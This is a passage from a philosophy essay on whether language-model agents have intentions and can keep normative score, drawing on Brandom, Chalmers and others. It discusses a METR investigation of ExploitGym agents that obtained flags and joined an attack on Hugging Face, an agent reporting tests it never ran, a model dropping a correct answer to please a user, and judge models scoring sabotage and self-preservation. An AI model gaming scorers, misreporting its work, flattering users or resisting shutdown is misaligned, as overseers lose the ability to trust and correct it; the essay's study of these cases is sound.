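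Goldstein and Levinstein go beyond interpretation in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by asking whether a language model has internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including causal and evolutionary ones. But a model can represent a scorer without intending anything about it, so METR's attribution depends more on the model's dispositions.

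Chalmers's *quasi-interpretivism* is more cautious. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and likewise for quasi-desires. The view leaves open whether the system has real beliefs and desires. It avoids the charge of circularity because it explains quasi-belief in terms of belief, a concept we already have, and does not try to explain belief itself. For the same reason, it does not explain what real intentions are.

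The account also needs a stricter test for quasi-intentions than whether a system's behaviour can be interpreted as showing them. Behaviour that fits two motives can be interpreted either way, so an ExploitGym agent would have both quasi-intentions, and METR could not ask which one led to its behaviour. If the system has only the quasi-intention that the *best* interpretation assigns, the dispute over what makes an interpretation best arises again.

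Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that systems qualify for quasi-desires too easily. ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements back into questions, would have had a quasi-desire to know more about whoever was typing. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in kind, and thinks we must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers could accept the result about ELIZA, since he does not claim that quasi-desires are desires. He could also point to differences in behaviour: ELIZA asked its questions whatever the circumstances, while Kimi's disclosures depended on what was in the files and who would read the email. This leaves open whether enough such differences would amount to the difference in kind that Congdon has in mind.

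### Objections to mental language

Other critics object to the vocabulary itself. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that we are more tempted to see models as human as they get better at imitating human language. Words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" add to the temptation. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on whether AI systems "scheme" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

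Some of this criticism applies to METR's work. It quotes the agents' vivid exclamations of excitement, and METR admits that AI models selected many of its anecdotes, which it could not always check. But its main conclusion also rests on what the agents did with the flags they already had, and METR counted labels across 100 agents, though without experimental controls. Aditya and Gerson come closer to what the critics ask for. They use words like "motive" freely, but they tie each one to a change in the test and a predicted change in behaviour. A reader who dislikes the word "motive" can restate their results as facts about which features of a situation make disclosure more or less likely.

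Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a system's words have literal meaning only if the system has intentions of the right kind, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. METR relied partly on the agents' words to find out what the agents intended. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about meaning, METR seems to have assumed that the agents had intentions in order to find out which ones.

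Davidson's interpreter faces a similar problem with Kurt, and solves it by testing a theory of his beliefs and meanings together. METR could similarly answer that the agents' behaviour is best predicted by the hypothesis that they meant what their English words normally mean and had the intentions they mentioned. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a hypothesis can predict well without being true. They could then accept METR's predictions while denying that these show what made the agents' words meaningful. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about language and cognition, and this is one such dispute.

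### How the rival theories treat METR's judgement

Each of the main positions on norms and interpretation gives a different account of what METR attributed.

A philosopher who accepts the first horn looks for a natural fact about the agents. Millikan would look to their history and ask which behaviour training had rewarded. If passing and solving the task nearly always went together in training, that history would not show which of them the agents learned to pursue, which is the problem Fodor raised about the frog. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to do so. Lewis's appeal to naturalness would exclude the motive that changes on 13 July, but it is less clear that naturalness favours an interest in scorers over an interest in solutions.

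Brandom would treat an intention as a commitment to act, and METR as a scorekeeper that attributes such commitments to the agents. METR in effect keeps two scores. In the first, the agents are committed to deceiving a check on their transcripts. The second draws on what METR knows, which is that there is no check and that the agents' own aim of passing required only that they submit the flag. But if METR alone attributes these commitments, the agents' intentionality is derived. It would be original only if the agents held one another to commitments. METR quotes a message in which one agent urges another to honour a commitment, but the wording alone does not show that either of them was bound by anything.

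For Kiesselbach, METR's judgement is part of a practice of calibration. It gives observers who had heard that the agents were stealing solutions a reason to adjust their view, and others can correct METR in turn. A person accused of theft could also object that she only wanted to see how the lock worked. The ExploitGym agents cannot answer, because OpenAI has switched off the model that nearly all of them ran on. If attributing an intention to a being requires calibration with that being, part of the practice is missing here. GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor substitute, since METR feared that it agreed with the agents too readily.

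Best-theory interpretationists hold that an agent intended to understand the scorer if the best theory of its dispositions assigns it that intention. On this view, METR could be wrong about an agent even if everyone who read the transcript agreed with METR. But if an agent's dispositions fit both motives equally well, neither was its primary motive, and no experiment could have found one. The 60 and 30 per cent figures may therefore reflect real differences between agents, or they may reflect a classifier that had to pick a motive even when neither was primary.

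## Whether machines can attribute norms as well as receive them

METR's investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol judge why a hundred other agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Outwardly, the model did what Omar does with Ruth. On Brandom's account, a speaker must keep score on other people as well as receive their attributions. So even if investigators are right to attribute commitments to a machine, that leaves open whether it can attribute any to others.

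### What a scorekeeper has to do

Omar distinguished what he thought followed from Ruth's claim from what she would accept, and he could have stopped taking her word. A language model that reads their conversation can probably fill in the whole table of scores. But describing a normative attitude is not enough to take it, because normative attitudes, for Brandom, are ways of treating people.

A software agent can come closer. Suppose a coding agent reads another agent's report that all the tests pass, then runs the tests and finds two failures. From then on it checks every report from that agent instead of relying on its word, as Omar might have done with Ruth.

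METR's work shows one way machine scorekeeping can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and so failed to distinguish what the agent took to be true from what was true. Gullible people make the same mistake, and a better model might avoid it.

A scorekeeper must also respond properly when someone challenges her own claims. Muhammad takes this standard from Brandom in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. Someone who gives a reason can lose her entitlement when an incompatibility appears, and how she repairs or withdraws her claim then binds her. Muhammad applies the standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. A single answer can reveal an incompatibility, but repair begins only when someone objects. Some changes of mind are not repairs, as when a model gives up "7 × 8 = 56", a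 claim it is still entitled to, because the user sounds annoyed.

Memory is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed during a conversation, but the text of the conversation remains available to it and can serve as the score. The record may disappear afterwards unless the software saves it, but a person who forgot each day's conversations overnight could still keep score during the day.

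### Fenoglio's asymmetry

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no improvement in a model's abilities would make it a scorekeeper. Its outputs prompt people to keep score, but the model keeps none. He sets out three conditions that hold in every exchange between a person and a language model:

- Only the person who receives an output enforces standards of correctness.
- Only people bear the commitments and are accountable for the consequences.
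- An output has standing in a conversation only if people take it up. If nobody reads it, it has none.

A 2024 Canadian case illustrates the condition about accountability. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's rules did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes a related problem with prose that makes stronger claims than the writer is entitled to. Readers may use an overstated claim as a premise and carry the error into further inferences, for which nobody will hold the writer accountable.

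Fenoglio calls his criterion for undertaking a commitment *positional*. Something meets it by having a place in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and where it bears the consequences. He says that no behaviour could show that a model meets the criterion, because no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status. He applies the same argument to research on introspection. Jack Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and found that the model could sometimes, but not reliably, report the concept. On the positional view, even a perfectly reliable report would not be a claim that the model had to answer for, so such experiments could not show that it meets Lauer's condition of self-consciousness.

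The argument about isolated systems applies to people too, since a human being considered alone also has only dispositions. A model that exchanges messages with millions of people, moreover, is not isolated. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that sophisticated behaviour cannot by itself establish that something takes part in the practice of giving reasons, and that chatbots only simulate assertion. The first claim seems right, but the second then needs support from something other than behaviour. For Fenoglio, that support is the model's lack of a position.

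Some models may be subject to what Brandom calls internal sanctions, which change what the offender is permitted to do. A firm might let a coding agent change its software without review, then withdraw that permission after the agent reports tests it never ran. If the agent still makes unreviewed changes, it breaks a further rule. Withdrawing the permission is an internal sanction, like the villagers' ban from the festival in Brandom's example.

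Fenoglio can reply that the firm granted the permission and remains answerable for the software. But a new employee's permissions also come from the firm, which may be answerable for her work as well. She differs from the software in that she can complain of unfair treatment, and her colleagues owe her a hearing. Hardly anyone thinks they owe one to a coding agent. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position, and rules out only that a machine could acquire it "from its own side". Children cannot acquire it that way either. Adults begin to hold children to their word and listen to their excuses as the children become able to give them. So abilities can give people a reason to confer standing, even though they do not confer it by themselves.

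The condition about uptake has an odd result when models write to one another. Fenoglio holds that messages between machines may have effects, but have no communicative standing if no person reads them. Suppose that one of the ExploitGym agents posted a false statement about the scorer and another corrected it. On his view, neither message had any standing until an investigator opened the file weeks later, even though the correction had already had its effect. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) quotes conversation analysts who hold that the participants themselves produce and maintain the order of a conversation by orienting to social rules. The dispute is over whether the agents were participants in that sense, but the date on which an investigator read their messages seems irrelevant to that question.

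### Brandom on artificial intelligence

Brandom discussed machines in *Between Saying and Doing*, well before today's language models. He takes the central claim of classical artificial intelligence to be that a computer program could specify everything that something must do to talk. He then generalises this claim, because he thinks the interesting question is whether we can break the ability to talk into simpler abilities that creatures without language could have, as we can break long division into simpler steps.

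Brandom doubts that we can, because of how speakers revise their commitments. When Ruth learns about the stump, she has to reconsider whether the mushroom is a chanterelle, but not what she paid for her basket. In principle, any new claim could bear on any old one, and every event changes endlessly many properties. Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for a particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. A speaker has to ignore nearly all such changes. Brandom thinks that a creature without language could not pick out most of these properties, and so could not have the ability to ignore the right ones. This is a version of the *frame problem* in artificial intelligence.

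He offers training as an alternative. A teacher responds to what the pupil does, the pupil tries again, and the course of the lesson depends on how the pupil reacts. Training doesn't require a list of steps that would produce the ability in every learner.

Language models learn from examples and feedback too, so Brandom's doubt does not count against them as it did against hand-written programs. They also seem to manage much of what worried him, since a model that learns about the stump will usually reconsider the chanterelle and leave the basket alone. But a trained network still runs on additions and multiplications that a pocket calculator could perform. If such a network can talk, talking does break down into abilities that non-speakers have, even though no programmer could have written out the steps. A follower of Brandom must either accept that conclusion or show that the network is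 not really talking.

### The case for machine speakers

Simonelli accepts the possibility. In *Sapience without Sentience*, he starts from the inferentialist view that someone who has mastered a word's inferential role possesses the concept it expresses. Mastering "red" includes knowing that whatever is red is coloured and that nothing is red and green all over. He argues that training on text could in principle be enough for such mastery, and that a model could therefore understand what it says without being conscious of anything.

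Brandom would ask for more with "red", because he counts moves from perception to speech and from speech to action as part of its use. Someone blind from birth never makes the first kind of move by sight, yet she can discuss colours, learn which things are red and correct other people's mistakes about them. But she has other senses, and a text-only system would have none.

The argument extends to scorekeeping if models can master the words that make it explicit. "She claims that", "you are committed to" and "he has no right to say so" have inferential roles like any other expression, and people often use them in written quarrels. If mastering the role of "committed" is enough to have the concept, a model that has mastered it can think of someone *as* committed. This seems the strongest case for machine scorekeepers, because it uses Brandom's own account of concepts and does not depend on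 how people feel about machines.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the starting point of Simonelli's argument. They do not accept the reply that relations between concepts could give a model's outputs meaning without any intentions. The gerrymandering problem also limits what the argument can show. A model's past inferences with "red" fit many inferential roles, and it has mastered the ordinary one only if that is the role by which its dispositions should be judged. Simonelli can say that the model learned the word from us and that our norms therefore apply to it, as they do to a pupil who learns to add. But being subject to our norms does not yet make the model one of those who institute them.

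Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* reports a position in between, which he attributes to Pete Wolfendale and sums up in the title. LLMs might be in the game in something like the way a small child is when her family lets her join a card game and quietly corrects her mistakes. Her cards affect everyone else's choices, but her moves stay within the rules mostly because of the others.

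### Norms from inside and dispositions from outside

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, try to fit language models into Brandom's theory without giving up naturalism. Following work by Sapalski, they apply Hart's distinction between internal and external points of view. Participants in a language game follow its norms, while an observer outside the game can describe the same norms as a set of dispositions. On this proposal, Brandom was wrong to think that dispositions leave norms out, because describing the dispositions is a way of describing the norms from an external point of view.

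Their example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If w is the score of the preferred answer and l that of the other, training reduces the quantity

−ln σ(w − l), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

This quantity is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher and about 2.13 when it scores that answer two points lower, so training pushes the scores towards the human preference. Further training then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from its original version. Arai and Tsugawa compare negative feedback to Brandom's sanctions and conclude that what a model ought to say depends on these preferences and the reward model built on them.

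The first horn of the dilemma applies here. Suppose that in every pair people preferred the accurate answer, which also happened to be the longer one. Their choices then fit both "be accurate" and "be long". A long false answer violates the first norm but satisfies the second, and the reward model may score it highly. From outside, we find a network disposed to reward length and people who would have objected if asked. To say that the network has got the norm *wrong*, we need to know which of these dispositions matters. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that some small circuits inside language models, which copy or suppress earlier words, may be key to explaining norms without reducing them to dispositions. But these circuits are also mechanisms, and somebody still has to say when they are working properly.

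They could answer from the internal point of view, where accuracy is what people were asking for. Only someone who already understands the practice can give that answer, which is why Lauer denied that either point of view could replace the other. If norms are dispositions, the observer has to find them among the many patterns that the behaviour fits, but if they are only what participants see, the observer's description does not explain them.

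Errors that everyone shares also cause trouble. Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, in which truth arises in the interaction between the model and people. They observe that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would produce the new sentence instead, and they conclude that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model. But the word "distort" implies that apples have a colour whatever the training data contain, which a consensus theory cannot easily explain.

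Human feedback is also largely one-sided, since people sanction the model but it does not sanction them. Fenoglio describes it as a way of recording human assessments and feeding them back into training, which does not make the model a scorekeeper. Arai and Tsugawa therefore add that models can now evaluate and reinforce one another's outputs with no human present, and so each model has other models to sanction. This arrangement resembles Haugeland's community of conformists, and it needs the same explanation of which norm the sanctions enforce.

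### Whether people would let a machine correct their words

According to Kiesselbach's participation thesis, we should call something a speaker only if we are prepared to give it authority over how we talk. People already accept many corrections from machines. A student whose chatbot tells her that "disinterested" means impartial may change her essay without checking further. But she might do the same after consulting a dictionary, which has only the authority of the people whose usage it records.

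A better test is a case where the machine departs from established usage. The ExploitGym agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen a flag in the wrong way. An investigator who thought the word meant someone had tampered with the agent would have misread the messages, so the agents' usage set the standard for interpreting them. The thesis requires more than this, because a scholar of Sumerian also follows the usage of her tablets without changing how she talks to her colleagues. The waiter gained authority over "water" only when a customer began to order in his terms.

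Machines also influence usage without anyone granting them authority. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that speakers on YouTube used "delve", a word ChatGPT favours, more often after ChatGPT was released. Later models learn from what people now say and write, which creates the kind of feedback loop that Kiesselbach's first premise describes. But few of these speakers thought that ChatGPT had shown them how they *ought* to speak. Advertisements also spread words, although people don't argue with them about what those words mean.

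People argue with chatbots. If a model objects that a user has confused "infer" with "imply", she may accept the correction, or she may give a counterexample that leads the model to withdraw it. Each can correct the other in that conversation, much as in the restaurant. She may be giving authority to the model or only to the English speakers whose usage it learned. If she went on using a distinction that the model was the first to draw, that would show she was giving authority to the model itself. Kiesselbach's account doesn't rule this out. His Martian lacked authority because it could not join in human practices, and a chatbot takes part in at least some of them.

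### Models that rate the intentions of other models

Investigators increasingly have to rely on models to review what other models have done, because there is too much text for people to read. Suppose one model classifies an agent as having wanted to see the scorer, and investigators trust that classification because a second model gives the same one. If they trust the second model only because the first rates it as reliable, their evidence is circular.

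People can break this circle by reading a random sample of the transcripts and labeling the motives before they see the models' answers. Their labels may be wrong, but they do not depend on the models' labels. People can also run experiments, as Aditya and Gerson did.

A high rate of agreement can mislead here. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 97 of the 100 agents a label for interest in the scorer. A rater who gave all 100 that label without reading any transcripts would agree with GPT-5.6 Sol 97 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. In this example p and c are both 0.97, so kappa is 0.

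Anthropic's *Introducing Bloom* (2025) describes a tool in which one model creates situations for another, and a judge model scores the resulting transcripts for behaviour such as sabotage or self-preservation. Staff labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A rank correlation of 1 means two raters put the transcripts in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

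These figures support using the better judge to find the worst transcripts, but they do not measure how often the judge and the human agreed. A judge that scored every transcript two points above the human would reach a correlation of 1 without ever agreeing. The scores also cover only behaviour, so two raters could agree that an agent had resisted being switched off and still disagree about whether it wanted to survive or to finish its task.

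A different circle arises if the ratings are supposed to *make it true* that an agent has an intention. Suppose agent A has the intention to see the scorer because model B attributes that intention to it, and B's attribution has its content because A interprets B. Kriegel's chain of interpreters then forms a loop, which does not settle whether A wants to see the scorer or the solutions.

A human cannot break this circle by reading the transcripts. If she answers "the scorer", she has nothing to check her answer against, since on this theory there is no intention apart from the attributions. If her attribution counts for no more than the models', it is just one more attribution, and the circle remains. If it settles the matter, the agent's intentionality is derived from her, and what gives *her* attribution its content still has to be explained.

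Best-theory interpretationists avoid the loop, because for them an agent's intentions depend on its dispositions and the models' ratings are only evidence. Brandom cannot treat attitudes as mere evidence, so he has to say what would follow if models kept score on one another. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play a game in which randomly paired players gained points by choosing the same name. Shared conventions emerged although no player could see the whole group. Fenoglio denies that these are norms until people take them up. They also fail Haugeland's standard, because the players lost points for a mismatch but did not censure one another. If they had, a theorist could have described them as enforcing a norm about names, but their behaviour would also have fitted many other norms. The same is true of the villagers who guard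 the hut, so this difficulty is no reason to deny norms to machines in particular.
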